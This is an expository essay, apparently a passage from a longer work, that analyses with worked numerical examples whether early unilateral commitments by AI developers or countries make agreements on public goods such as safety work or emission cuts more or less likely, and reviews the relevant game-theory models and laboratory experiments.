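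The 75% and 50% figures apply only if the talks end after a single offer and B believes that they will. If B refuses a payment of 5, a committed A learns that cB is above 5. It would then like to offer 7.5, which half of the remaining possible Bs would accept if they expected no further offers. If B foresaw this second offer, it might refuse the first even if 5 would cover its cost. An uncommitted A also has a reason to make a second offer, because after a refusal it could still propose the deal with no side payment, which every B would accept if it were the last offer.

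The model also assumes that both sides keep any agreement they reach and that they can make side payments. Side payments reduce the commitment's effect on the chance of agreement. If the developers could not pay each other, the only possible deal would have no side payment. Every B would accept that deal without a commitment, but every B with a c above 0 would refuse it after a commitment, so the chance of agreement would fall from 100% to zero.

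A less obvious assumption is that A can offer only one package, in which both developers contribute. An uncommitted A might do better by also offering to sell its own contribution separately. Let cA be 4 again, and suppose A offers B two options. In the first, both contribute and B pays A 5. In the second, A contributes alone and B pays A 10. If c is below 5, B prefers the first option. If c is higher, B gets 0 from the second option, the same as from refusing, and by the usual convention accepts it. A gets 11 in the first case and 6 in the second, for an average of 8.5, compared with 6.4 from its best single offer.

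Both developers then contribute only half the time, as often as when A commits first. Committing first would no longer change the chance that B joins in, but A would lose the 10 that it could otherwise have charged for its own contribution. The gap between 75% and 50% therefore arises because A has to sell its contribution and buy B's in a single bargain. This single-bargain assumption seems to fit talks in which nobody will pay a party to act alone, but it is restrictive where the parties can write more flexible contracts.

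Models with richer contracts give different results. Lamprecht and Thum describe a 2014 model by Helm and Wirl in which the proposer offers a menu of contracts designed to suit parties with different private information. The parties always reach an agreement, but neither ends up with the ideal level of emissions because of the private information. Helm and Wirl also find, in *Climate policies with private information*, that private information can give the country that proposes the contract a reason to act unilaterally before the negotiations, which A would never do in Konrad and Thum's model.

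## Does a lower chance of agreement mean less of the public good?

In the running example, A's commitment lowers the chance of agreement from 75% to 50% but leaves the average number of contributions unchanged. Without the commitment, both developers contribute 75% of the time and neither contributes otherwise, so the average is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. With it, A always contributes and B contributes half the time, so the average is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

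The averages match because the commitment adds a contribution as often as it removes one. It removes B's contribution in the quarter of cost pairs where the developers agree only without the commitment, and adds A's in the quarter where they don't agree with or without it.

The expected total surplus is the same too, although this takes more work to show.

### Who gets the surplus?

In talks without a commitment, A's value as a buyer is V = 20 − cA and its best price is x = V/2, so A gains x from each agreement. B accepts with probability x/10, which makes A's expected payoff x²/10. When B accepts, its cost averages half the price, so B's expected payoff is half of A's, or x²/20. As cA rises from 0 to 10, x falls evenly from 10 to 5, so x² averages 58.33. A therefore expects 5.83 and B expects 2.92.

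After committing, A loses cA on its own contribution, or 5 on average. Half the time, A also pays B 5 for a contribution worth 10 to A, which adds 2.5 on average. A's expected payoff is therefore −2.5. B always gets 10 from A's contribution. Half the time, B also receives 5 for making a contribution that would otherwise leave it 2.5 worse off on average. This adds 1.25, so B's expected payoff is 11.25.

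| | No commitment | A commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of agreement | 75% | 50% |
| Expected contributions | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A's expected payoff | 5.83 | −2.5 |
| B's expected payoff | 2.92 | 11.25 |
| Expected total surplus | 8.75 | 8.75 |

If both developers always contributed, the expected surplus would be 10. Private costs therefore reduce the expected surplus by 1.25, with or without the commitment. The commitment moves 8.33 from A to B.

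These are averages over all possible costs, and the tie disappears once we fix A's cost. Suppose cA is 4. The commitment then lowers the chance of agreement from 80% to 50% and expected contributions from 1.6 to 1.5, but it raises the expected total surplus from 9.6 to 9.75. The lost contributions come from B when its cost is between 5 and 8, and each is worth an average of only 3.5 to the pair, net of cost. The added contributions come from A, and each is worth 6. The pair loses 3.5 with a 30% chance and gains 6 with a 20% chance, so the expected gain of 1.2 slightly exceeds the expected loss of 1.05.

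The commitment lowers the expected surplus when A's cost c is below about 3.3, because a developer with such a low cost would nearly always have reached a deal anyway. It raises the surplus when c is between about 3.3 and 10, and makes no difference when c is 10. Over the whole range of costs, the gains and losses cancel.

The equal averages also hide a difference in how the contributions are spread. With the commitment there is always at least one contribution, while without it there is none a quarter of the time. The example treats a second contribution as being worth as much as the first. If one working method for detecting dangerous behaviour were enough for both developers, a guaranteed first contribution would matter more than the average. If the safety work were useless unless both did it, the fall from 75% to 50% would be the number to look at. (Either change would also alter what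 A offers, so the percentages themselves would move.)

### The tie depends on evenly spread costs

A commitment adds A's contribution whenever the talks would have failed anyway, and loses B's contribution whenever it prevents an agreement that would otherwise have been reached. These two cases need not be equally likely.

Suppose that high costs are more common for both developers, with F(c) = (c/10)², so only a quarter of developers have a c below 5. A's best price is now two thirds of V, or 10 if that is lower. As when only B's costs were skewed this way, an uncommitted A with a c of 5 or less asks for no side payment, so a deal is certain. If A's c is above 5, the chance of agreement is ((20 − cA)/15)², which averages about 67%. The overall chance is 75.5%, lower than the earlier 85% because A's own costs now tend to be high too. Expected contributions are 1.51. After a commitment, the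 chance of agreement is 44%, as before, so expected contributions fall to 1.44.

Now suppose low costs are more common, with F(c) = (c/10)^½, so that about 71% of developers have a c below 5. A's best price is a third of V. Without a commitment, the chance of agreement is √((20 − cA)/30), which averages 74%, so expected contributions are 1.48. If A commits, it offers only 3.33, but 58% of Bs accept, and expected contributions rise to 1.58.

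| Costs of both developers | Chance of agreement | Expected contributions | Expected total surplus | Surplus if both always contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High costs more likely | 75% → 44% | 1.51 → 1.44 | 6.02 → 5.80 | 6.67 |
| Evenly spread | 75% → 50% | 1.50 → 1.50 | 8.75 → 8.75 | 10 |
| Low costs more likely | 74% → 58% | 1.48 → 1.58 | 11.18 → 11.80 | 13.33 |

In each cell, the arrow runs from no commitment to commitment. The chance of agreement falls in every row, but contributions and surplus can rise or fall. Konrad and Thum's result is about the probability of an efficient agreement, so we can't tell from it alone whether early commitments are bad for the public good. We would also need to know in some detail how costs are distributed, and nobody seems to know that for climate politics or AI safety.

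### Why would anyone commit?

Committing lowers A's own payoff whatever the distribution of B's costs, so an A that cared only about its own payoff would not commit. A committed A loses cA on its own contribution and can gain at most 10 from B's. It gains the full 10 only if B contributes without being paid, which no B with a positive cost will do. A committed A therefore always expects less than 10 − cA, which an uncommitted A could get for certain from the deal without a side payment. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested the model, they gave an extra five euros to the players who had to commit, to compensate them for this disadvantage.

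Real parties that commit early must have some other motive. Lamprecht and Thum mention the "warm glow" a politician may get from supporting a climate-friendly project, but if A gets that benefit no matter when it contributes, the benefit only lowers cA. In the running example, committing leaves A at least 7.5 worse off at every cA, so a lower cA gives A no reason to commit. If the warm glow pushed cA below zero, A would contribute even after failed talks, and a promise would be unnecessary.

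The benefit therefore has to come from going first. Supporters of early climate commitments hope for one such benefit, a head start in clean technology, but in the running example it would have to be worth at least 7.5 to A, which is most of what A's contribution is worth to B. The head start also would not make agreement more likely. A would get it whether or not B signed, so A's best offer would still be 5.

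Domestic politics is another possibility. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studies a country that cuts its emissions further than its own costs and benefits justify. He models this as an extra benefit, h, for each unit the country cuts. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, objects that h is unexplained. Hoel mentions the wish to set a good example, but an example cannot influence anyone in his model, and a country that understood how others would respond would have no reason to set one.

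Brandt's alternative is that early cuts can reveal low costs. If costs are similar across countries, a country that has learned they are low can show this by making cuts that would not be worthwhile at high costs. Other countries may then cut more themselves. Brandt also warns of a problem like the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. The country that moves first has the highest hopes for how others will respond, so it is likely to be disappointed. None of this can happen in the running example, because the two developers' costs are independent.

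### When early action changes the amount agreed

So far, an agreement has meant the same two contributions. But countries that negotiate over emissions can agree on larger or smaller cuts. Early action can then change the size of the agreed cuts, even if the countries all know each other's costs and the talks are certain to succeed.

Hoel's model shows what happens when there are no talks at all. Suppose that two countries, A and B, each benefit from their combined emission cuts, but that each further unit is worth less than the one before. When the combined cut is q, the next unit is worth 12 − q to each country, and a country's own nth unit costs it n. Left alone, each country cuts 4 units, for a total of 8. If A goes further and cuts 6, B's best response is to cut only 3. The total rises from 8 to 9, so half of A's extra effort is lost. A ends up 6.5 worse off and B 7 better off. (The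 numbers here and in the examples below are illustrations, not taken from the papers.)

Under Hoel's assumptions, as Brandt sets them out, the other country always offsets part of the extra cut but never all of it, though in practice it might not offset any. Bosetti and De Cian (2011), in *A Good Opening*, used a computer model of the climate and the economy to study how outsiders respond when a group of countries acts early. They argue that the outsiders' best response is partly to free-ride and demand more fossil fuel, and partly to adopt cleaner technologies that the group has introduced, which lowers their emissions.

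Hoel's more surprising finding is that a unilateral cut can raise total emissions if the countries then bargain. A simpler example than Hoel's shows how. Suppose each unit cut by either country is worth 6 to each country, and cutting n units costs a country n²/2. If talks fail, each country cuts 6 units, because a further unit would cost it more than 6. Country A makes country B a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which covers only their cuts because the countries cannot pay each other. A's best offer is to cut 10.76 units if B cuts 13.56, for a total of 24.32.

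Now suppose A has bound itself to cut at least 9 units whatever happens. This raises B's fallback from 54 to 72, and A can no longer get B to accept the larger share. A's best offer becomes 12 units each, or 24 in total. Although A has promised 3 more units than it would have cut on its own, the agreement delivers slightly less than before. The total surplus still rises from 142 to 144, because equal cuts cost less than unequal ones. If A had promised 12 units instead, the agreed total would have been 24.41, a little more than with no promise.

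Side payments would remove this effect. The countries would then agree on 12 units each in every case, and A's promise would change only the size of the payment, as it did for the two developers when both costs were known.

### Holding back before the talks

If committing to do more weakens a party's position, committing to do less should strengthen it. Wolfgang Buchholz and Kai Konrad made this argument in a 1994 model, which Lamprecht and Thum discuss as an example of commitment before negotiations. In the model, a country may choose a technology that makes emission cuts expensive, even though one that makes them cheaper is available at no extra cost. This commits it to doing little later, so other countries have to do more.

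Suppose again that the next unit is worth 12 − q to each country, but every unit now costs 4. Without an agreement, the countries cut 8 units in total, say 4 each, and each gets 48. If A adopts a technology that costs 5 per unit, it no longer wants to cut once the total reaches 7. B still wants a total of 8 and has to provide all of it, so A gets 64 and B gets 32. They would also get these payoffs if negotiations failed, so A's fallback in the talks is 16 higher because it chose the worse technology.

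With side payments, the two countries would still agree on 10 units, all made by B at a cost of 4 each. But if both give in to the same temptation, everyone's cost is 5 per unit. The best agreement then contains only 9.5 units of the public good, and each unit costs more than necessary.

Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, study the same temptation when a treaty is expected but not yet negotiated. Two regions first set their own policies, such as how much to invest in clean equipment, and later bargain over emissions with side payments. Costs are known by then, so they always agree. Each region receives what it would get without an agreement, plus a fixed share of the gains from agreeing that reflects its bargaining power.

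In this model, the prospect of talks makes both regions too lax beforehand. A region with strong bargaining power gains by making the other's fallback worse, which dirty equipment does by guaranteeing high emissions if the talks fail. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship. A region with weak bargaining power can expect little more than its own fallback, so it plans largely for the case without an agreement, in which it would emit more and benefit less from early investment. If damage from pollution rises faster as emissions grow, regions have a further incentive to be lax, because a region that is bound to pollute heavily makes others more eager to cut their emissions.

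Their example of investment in equipment shows how much this can matter. Each converted unit is worth 6 to each region, and converting n units in one period costs n²/2. The pair would do best if each region converted 12 units before the talks and 12 after, for a total of 24. With no talks, each would convert 6 units in each period, for a total of 12. When the regions expect to negotiate later, each converts only 6 units beforehand and then 12 under the agreement, for a total of 18.

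A region stops at 6 for the same reason that A's promise was so expensive. The other region will not pay for early units that it would enjoy even if the talks failed, so a region that converts one more gets back only its own 6, however strong its bargaining position.

This example also shows that an early commitment increases the public good when the early work comes on top of whatever the parties agree later. If one region were bound to convert 12 units before the talks, the later agreement would still add 12, bringing its total to 24. That region would be 18 worse off and the other 36 better off. In the example of bargaining without side payments, A's promised 9 units counted towards the 12 it later agreed to, so the promise changed A's bargaining position without adding any work.

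Even when agreement is certain, it can provide no more of the public good than if there had been no talks. Beccherle and Tirole apply their model to regions that can sell permits for future emissions before they negotiate. A region sells these permits in advance only if it expects a later negotiation, and selling them commits it to higher emissions. When demand for permits is linear and a government values its firms' emissions at the profit they bring, the additional permits exactly cancel the cuts that the regions later negotiate, so emissions are the same as if the regions had never negotiated. Beccherle and Tirole find that in other cases delayed talks can even lead to higher emissions than no talks.

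They assume that any private information relevant to the bargaining has come out by the time the regions negotiate, and they leave the harder case, where some of it is still private, to later research. They suggest that this research might explain, for example, Europe's commitment before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level, or by 30% if there was a satisfactory agreement. Some observers thought that European politicians had weakened their position by making concessions before the talks and showing how eager they were for a deal. Others saw the pledge as a signal of good intentions that could start serious negotiations.

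## Do people in the laboratory behave as the model predicts?

Europe's pledge before Copenhagen cannot show whether early commitments help, because nobody could observe the same talks without the pledge. In a laboratory, researchers can run negotiations both with and without a commitment. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested Konrad and Thum's model, they found fewer agreements after a commitment in all three settings. However, in the setting where people played the model's full game without talking first, the difference could have been due to chance.

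### How the experiment worked

The 360 participants played for money at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each participant was either an A-player or a B-player throughout. They bargained over the two contributions of the running example, with c a whole number from 1 to 9. A-players could propose any whole-number side payment from −10 to 10. In half of the treatments, A was already committed.

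Each session had five A-players and five B-players. Every A-player bargained once with every B-player, so each person bargained five times. Each treatment had six sessions, giving 150 bargains, and nobody took part in more than one treatment. Before starting, participants practised for three rounds against a computer that always maximised its own payoff. Their screens showed payoff tables, so they did not have to work out the payoffs.

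The three settings differed in what happened before the offer and after a refusal. In the first, a refusal ended the game, and the computer set all contributions to zero except those A had already promised. In the second, players decided for themselves whether to contribute after a refusal. The third was the same as the second, except that players chatted by text for three minutes after learning their own costs and before the offer.

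With whole-number costs, the model's predictions differ slightly from the 75% and 50% in the running example. If A has made a commitment, A should still offer 5, which now covers five of B's nine possible costs, so B should accept 56% of the time. Without a commitment, the prediction is between 80% and 85%, depending on which offer A makes when two offers are equally good.

| | No commitment | A commits first | Difference |
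|---|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 80–85% | 56% | 25–30 points |
| No choice after a refusal | 72% | 36% | 36 points |
| Free choice after a refusal | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| Free choice and chat | 91% | 73% | 18 points |

The differences in the first and third settings are highly significant (p < 0.001). In the second setting, p is 0.204, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if the commitment had no effect.

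### Committed players offered too little

In the first setting, the gap was wider than predicted mainly because of what A-players offered. Committed A-players offered B an average of 0.77, although the model predicts 5. Uncommitted A-players were slightly more generous than predicted, asking B for an average of 1.69 instead of 2.40. If all committed A-players had offered 5, and B-players had accepted whenever this covered their cost, the agreement rate would have been about 56% and the gap about 16 points instead of 36.

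Some features of the offers matched the model. Uncommitted A-players in the first two settings tended to ask for more when their own costs were higher, while committed players' offers were almost unrelated to their costs. But committed players' offers varied greatly, and some asked B to pay them, although no B-player could gain by accepting.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the low offers may be due to inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs strong enough that people will give up money to make them more equal. After committing, A is already at a disadvantage, and paying B 5 as well would leave A with 5 − cA and B with 15 − cB.

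This explanation seems incomplete, because a refusal leaves A even further behind, with −cA against B's 10. To see how much inequality aversion could matter, suppose that every unit by which B ends up ahead feels to A like an additional loss of α. This follows a well-known formula by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the running example, if B accepts any payment that covers its cost, A's best offer is

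t = (10 + 10α)/(2 + 3α).

The best offer is 5 when α is 0 and 4 when α is 1, and it never falls below 3.3, however much A dislikes inequality. Dislike of inequality therefore cannot fully explain an average of 0.77. Some A-players may have hoped that B would take pity on them, and others may not have realised how strong B's position was.

### B-players worked against the prediction

B-players' choices narrowed the gap that these offers would otherwise have produced. For each treatment, the next table compares the share of offers that would have left B at least as well off as a refusal, assuming that nobody contributed voluntarily afterwards, with the share that B-players accepted. Both shares are calculated from the experiment's counts.

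| Setting | Commitment | Offers that left B no worse off | Offers B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No choice after a refusal | No | 94% | 72% |
| | Yes | 32% | 36% |
| Free choice after a refusal | No | 87% | 55% |
| | Yes | 41% | 47% |
| Free choice and chat | No | 99% | 91% |
| | Yes | 49% | 73% |

B-players turned down many profitable offers from uncommitted A-players and accepted some losing offers from committed ones. If they had accepted all the offers that left them no worse off, and no others, the commitment would have lowered the agreement rate by at least 45 percentage points in every setting.

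In the first setting, B-players refused 25 of the 129 offers from uncommitted A-players that would have made them strictly better off. This looks like negative reciprocity, accepting a loss to punish someone who treated you badly. Inequality aversion could also explain it, since A's best offer in the running example leaves A with 8 and B with only 2 when their costs are 4 and 6. In experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers, people often reject those they consider unfair.

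After a commitment, B-players accepted 11 of the 102 offers that left them worse off than refusing. Hoffmann and colleagues see this as a form of positive reciprocity, in which people reward others at their own expense. But A had not chosen to be generous, so B-players may instead have felt sorry for A or wanted both contributions to go ahead.

### Why did the gap almost close in the second setting?

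Without a commitment, the agreement rate fell from 72% to 55% when players could choose whether to contribute after a refusal. B-players turned down 41 of 122 profitable offers (34%), compared with 19% in the first setting. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the change to B-players who hoped to benefit without paying if A contributed anyway.

Refusing an apparently profitable offer could then be in B's own interest. For example, if A asks a B-player with a c of 6 for 2, accepting brings B 2, but refusing and contributing nothing would bring B 10 if A still contributed. B expects to gain more by refusing if it thinks the chance of this is above 20%. In the model, B knows that this chance is zero. Hoffmann and colleagues' working paper does not report how often players contributed after a refusal, so we can't tell whether B-players' hopes were realistic.

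After a commitment, this hope gives B no new reason to refuse, since A's contribution is already certain. Yet the agreement rate rose from 36% to 47%, partly because A-players offered an average of 1.98 instead of 0.77. It isn't clear why they offered more, since the only new option was for B to contribute after refusing. The rise in agreement accounts for 11 of the 28 points by which the gap narrowed. Some of the narrowing may therefore be chance, as different people played in each treatment.

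### What talking changed

The chat raised the agreement rate both with and without a commitment, but for different reasons. With the chat, uncommitted A-players offered B 0.22 on average, with a median of exactly 0, and their offers hardly depended on their own costs. Most of them had therefore moved closer to proposing the safe deal with no side payment. Of their 150 offers, 147 would have made B strictly better off, and B-players refused only 11 of those.

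Committed A-players had no such safe deal to propose. Their offers rose to an average of 2.84, but only 52 of the 150 would have made B strictly better off. The agreement rate was high mostly because B-players were willing to accept a loss. They accepted 39 of 76 losing offers, compared with 10 of 88 without the chat. More than a third of the agreements with committed A-players left B with less than it would have got by refusing and contributing nothing.

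Players also used the chat to talk about their private costs, although they were free to lie. Counting each player in each bargain as one case, players stated a cost in 71% of cases without a commitment and 42% of cases with one. About 60% of these statements were true without a commitment, and 69% with one.

Uncommitted pairs were more open, which Hoffmann and colleagues consider consistent with the wider gap in this setting. Their counts support this only in part. Without a commitment, 94% of players who had stated a cost reached agreement, compared with 84% of those who had not. After a commitment, the rates were 72% and 73%, so stating a cost made no visible difference.

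Promises made in the chat predicted the outcome better. Among players who had explicitly agreed to a deal in the chat, 97% reached a deal without a commitment and 90% did with a commitment. Among the others, the rates were 80% and 53%. This does not prove that the promises caused the agreements, since pairs who were already close to a deal may have been more likely to make promises.

### How strong is the support for the model?

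Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that their results strongly support the model. The effect has the same direction in all three settings, even though many players did not maximise their payoffs. The first setting also shows that a commitment can greatly reduce agreement when both sides know that a refusal will end all cooperation. But the second setting is the closest to the game that Konrad and Thum analysed, because players still make the final decision about whether to contribute, which the first setting replaces with the outcome the theory predicts.

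In the second setting, the commitment's effect on the agreement rate is statistically insignificant and imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 3. This is compatible with a moderate harmful effect or with none, but not with the predicted fall of at least 25 points.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimate that, with the side payment and B's cost held constant, the commitment lowers the chance that B accepts by 51, 38 and 35 percentage points in the three settings. All three effects are significant. However, the same side payment is a much worse deal for B after a commitment. The estimates show that B-players recognised this difference, but not how much the commitment lowers agreement once A can change its offer, which is the question the model addresses.

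Another weakness is that the significance tests treat all 150 bargains in a treatment as independent. Hoffmann and colleagues justify this by noting that no two players met more than once. But 30 A-players made all 150 offers, and someone who makes a stingy offer in one bargain will probably make another in the next. Players may also have carried over what they learned from earlier partners.

In an extreme case, a player's five bargains might provide no more information than one, leaving each treatment with only 30 independent observations. The gap in the first setting would still be significant, but the gap with chat would just miss significance at the usual 5% level. The true loss of precision is probably smaller, though it could be larger if players in the same session strongly influenced one another.

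Finally, the experimenters imposed the commitment, and B-players might respond more generously to someone who had chosen to make a sacrifice. Hoffmann and colleagues expect no A-player to commit voluntarily. They argue that even an A-player who disliked inequality would do better to stay uncommitted and propose the deal with no side payment. They add that earlier experiments with voluntary first moves found no more reciprocity than theirs did, and that in one sequential bargaining experiment people took great advantage of voluntary commitments.

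The first part of this reply explains why voluntary commitments would be rare, but not how B-players would respond to the few people who made them. The second part is more relevant, though much of the evidence comes from experiments without bargaining.

### Did the players contribute less?

As in the running example, a lower agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer contributions. If nobody contributed after a refusal except a committed A, the average number of contributions would be twice the agreement rate without a commitment and one plus the agreement rate with one.

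| Setting | No commitment | A commits first |
|---|---|---|
| No choice after a refusal | 1.44 | 1.36 |
| Free choice after a refusal | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Free choice and chat | 1.82 | 1.73 |

By this count, the commitment slightly reduced contributions in the first and third settings but raised them by about a third in the second. There, the agreement rate fell only slightly, so few of B's contributions were lost, and A's promise meant that A contributed even in the many bargains that would have failed anyway.

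The figures for the second and third settings leave out voluntary contributions after a refusal, and these could change the comparison. In the second setting, 45% of bargains without a commitment ended in refusal. If each player had contributed in about 41% of those cases, and no B-player had contributed after refusing a committed A, the two averages would be equal. That rate is conceivable because people in other experiments often contribute against their own financial interest.

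### Leading by example

Many experiments study what happens when one person contributes first and the others respond. In a typical version, four people each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common fund. Every unit in the fund pays 0.4 to each of the four, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each unit while the group gains 0.6. Güth and colleagues adapted this game in 2007 so that one member, the leader, contributes first and the others see the amount before choosing their own.

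Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023), in *Leading-by-example*, pooled the individual decisions from 14 studies of this kind, including the one by Güth and colleagues. On average, people contributed 51% of their money in groups with a leader and 38% in groups without one. In the 11 studies that tested both kinds of group, having a leader raised contributions by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls. Contributions declined over repeated rounds in both kinds of group but stayed higher in those with a leader.

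Followers tend to give more when the leader gives more. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that each additional unit from the leader goes with about 0.7 units from each follower. They also cite a 2012 study in which Gächter and colleagues asked followers to decide how much to give for each amount the leader might contribute. Those followers also tended to give more when the leader's contribution was larger.

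Followers matched only part of what leaders gave. Leaders gave 60% of their money and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than the rest of their group. A separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer, 2023), similarly finds that followers contribute about 79% as much as the leader on average. It also finds that only a small proportion of people are willing to lead.

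These studies improve on the imposed commitment because the leaders chose how much to give. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only studies with randomly chosen leaders, so their results show how people respond to a voluntary contribution from an appointed leader, not to someone who volunteered to go first.

Results from climate policy experiments are less consistent. Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, tested Hoel's model with groups of five participants, each representing a country, who chose emission cuts over ten rounds. A self-interested country that moves first should cut less than it would if all five chose at the same time, because the others will partly make up the difference. But in 10 of the 12 groups with a leader, the leader did the opposite and made cuts close to the best level for the group as a whole.

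The followers cooperated almost to the end in three of those ten groups, but in the other seven most of them took advantage of the leader. Average total cuts were still higher with a leader (297 compared with 247 in one version of the game, and 282 compared with 252 in the other), while the best total for the group was about 400. Neither increase was statistically significant, but Sturm and Weimann had only six groups in each treatment, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

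*The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* had the same 12 groups play with and without a leader, which made the comparison more sensitive. When a leader set a good example, followers put 15% less on average into an activity that harmed everyone, a significant difference.

The leadership experiments suggest that a visible first contribution usually leads others to contribute somewhat more, at some cost to the leader. They cannot show whether it makes agreement more likely, because the players do not negotiate. A follower decides only how much to give, whereas B in the bargaining experiment also has to decide whether A's offer is good enough, and a commitment makes refusing more attractive.

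### What have later experiments added?

Hoffmann and colleagues published their study in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2015. EconPapers, a database of economics research, listed seven citations of it in April 2025, and there appears to be no published replication. The most useful replication would repeat the second setting with more participants, record what players do after a refusal, and let some A-players choose whether to commit.

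The closest later experiment is probably *Contracting under Asymmetric Information and Externalities* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2020). In the game, player A can carry out a project that benefits player B and is always worthwhile for the pair. Sometimes the project is also worthwhile for A alone, but only A knows when. B can offer to pay A, and if they do not agree, A can still carry out the project.

Nobody makes a commitment in this game, but B must similarly decide whether to pay for a project that A may carry out anyway. In theory, B will offer enough to secure the project if its own benefit is large, but will risk the project not happening if the benefit is small. When the project was not worthwhile for A alone and B's benefit was small, take-it-or-leave-it offers rarely led to the project, as predicted. When B's benefit was large, A carried out the project in most cases, but the rate was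 well below the predicted 100%. Nieken and Schmitz attribute the shortfall partly to mild inequality aversion among A-players and partly to mistakes by B-players, whose offers improved with experience.

Free-form bargaining with chat produced significantly more projects than take-it-or-leave-it offers when B's benefit was large, though still fewer than is theoretically possible. When A would not have gone ahead alone, agreement was more likely if A openly said so and mentioned honesty and trust, and less likely if A discussed fairness.

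## When can an early contribution make agreement more likely?

Konrad and Thum's result reverses if the developer that has not committed makes the offer. In the running example, the chance of agreement rises from 75% to 100% when A commits and B proposes the terms.

### If the uncommitted developer makes the offer

Once A has committed, refusing B's offer leaves it with −cA, and accepting leaves it with 10 − cA − t. A therefore accepts any t up to 10, whatever cA is. B knows this limit exactly, so it asks for 10. A is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, accepts. B ends up with 20 − cB instead of the 10 it would get without a deal, so it wants to make this offer for every possible value of cB.

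Without the commitment, B does not know cA, and A accepts only if 10 − cA − t is at least 0. B therefore faces the same pricing problem that A faced as the proposer. B's best request is cB/2, which A accepts with probability 1 − cB/20. When cB is 6, for example, B asks for 3 and A accepts 70% of the time. Averaged over all costs, the chance of agreement is 75%, the same as when A proposes.

| Who makes the offer | Chance of agreement | Expected contributions | Expected total surplus | A's expected payoff |
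|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% → 50% | 1.5 → 1.5 | 8.75 → 8.75 | 5.83 → −2.5 |
| B | 75% → 100% | 1.5 → 2 | 8.75 → 10 | 2.92 → −5 |
| A coin toss decides | 75% → 75% | 1.5 → 1.75 | 8.75 → 9.38 | 4.38 → −3.75 |

The arrows show the change from no commitment to a commitment by A. If a coin toss decides who proposes, the harm in one case exactly offsets the benefit in the other, and the chance of agreement stays at 75%. This exact offset depends on costs being evenly spread. If both developers' costs instead follow one of the two uneven distributions used earlier, and a coin toss still decides who proposes, A's commitment lowers the chance of agreement from about 75% to 72% when high costs are more likely and raises it from 74% to 79% when low costs are more likely.

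The effect of A's commitment depends on what the proposer has to guess. The commitment takes A's cost out of the bargain, so when B proposes, it has nothing left to guess. When A proposes, the commitment doesn't reduce its uncertainty, because A already knew its own cost. A still has to guess B's cost, and it now has less to lose from a refusal. Konrad and Thum attribute their result to smaller gains from cooperation, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the gains shrink by the same amount whoever proposes. An agreement adds 20 − cA − cB to the total surplus without the commitment and only 10 − cB with it.

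A rate of 100% is probably too optimistic for real people. A gains nothing by accepting B's offer, which leaves A with −cA and B with 20 − cB. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, B-players received the offers instead of making them, and they turned down many that were better for them than this one is for A. B could make acceptance more likely by asking for less than 10, but it would have to guess how much less.

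The result also requires B to know what its contribution is worth to A, because the commitment removes A's cost from the bargain but does not reveal A's benefit. If only A knew this value, and it could lie anywhere from 5 to 15, B with cB = 6 would do best to ask for 10.5, and A would accept only 45% of the time.

The reversal doesn't give A a reason to commit either, because when B proposes, committing leaves A between 7.5 and 10 worse off, depending on cA. If A can choose the terms, it does better with the deal with no side payment, which also makes agreement certain and leaves every A exactly 10 better off than committing and then paying B's price. Committing makes sense as a way to reach agreement only if B controls the terms and A cares about the outcome for reasons beyond its own payoff.

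### What does an early contribution reveal?

So far the commitment has carried no information, because nobody chose it. A party that chooses to contribute early may reveal information. Schwerhoff's (2016) survey, *The economics of leadership in climate change mitigation*, notes that other countries may take a leader's action as a sign of its preferences or of how valuable the goal is, and adjust their own policies.

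In the running example, B would naturally infer that A has a low cost if A contributes early. If A makes the later offer, this information is useless to B, whose payoff does not depend on cA. If B makes the offer, the information hurts A. Suppose A has done a small piece of safety work that reveals its cost to be 4, but its main contribution is still open to negotiation. If B's own cost is 6, it would have asked for 3 without this information, leaving A with 3, but it now asks for 6, leaving A with nothing.

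Better information could save only the deals in which A has a high cost. If cA were 8, A would refuse to pay 3, although both developers would gain if A paid 2 or less. A would like to prove that its cost is high, but contributing early suggests that it is low.

Brandt finds the same problem in a model of countries that choose their emission cuts without negotiating. Each country's costs are private and unrelated to the others'. When countries believe that another has high costs, they expect it to cut little, so they cut more themselves. Every country therefore wants to appear to have high costs, and one that really does can prove it only by cutting even less than it otherwise would. Brandt concludes that private information alone does not make unilateral action a good example, and likens this behaviour to free-riding.

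An early contribution can help only if it reveals something that makes the other party want to do more. In the models below, the other party learns about its own costs or about whether its partner will keep a promise.

### Learning that the work is cheap

In Brandt's more optimistic model, no country knows the common cost at first, and one country pays to learn it. Early cuts can then reveal that costs are low everywhere. The country resembles Hermalin's informed leader, except that it chooses whether to become informed.

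The running example needs two changes to illustrate this. (The numbers are not Brandt's.) The cost of contributing is now the same for both developers, either 8 or 16 with equal odds, and neither knows which. Each contribution is still worth 10 to each developer, which is less than the expected cost of 12, so neither contributes.

Now A pays for a study and learns that the cost is 8. If B knew this, it would contribute in its own interest, and A would gain 10. But A cannot convince B just by saying so, because A would also want B to believe the cost was 8 if it were 16. Contributing wouldn't prove it either. If the cost were 16 and A's contribution persuaded B to contribute, A would lose 6 on its own contribution and gain 10 from B's, a net gain of 4.

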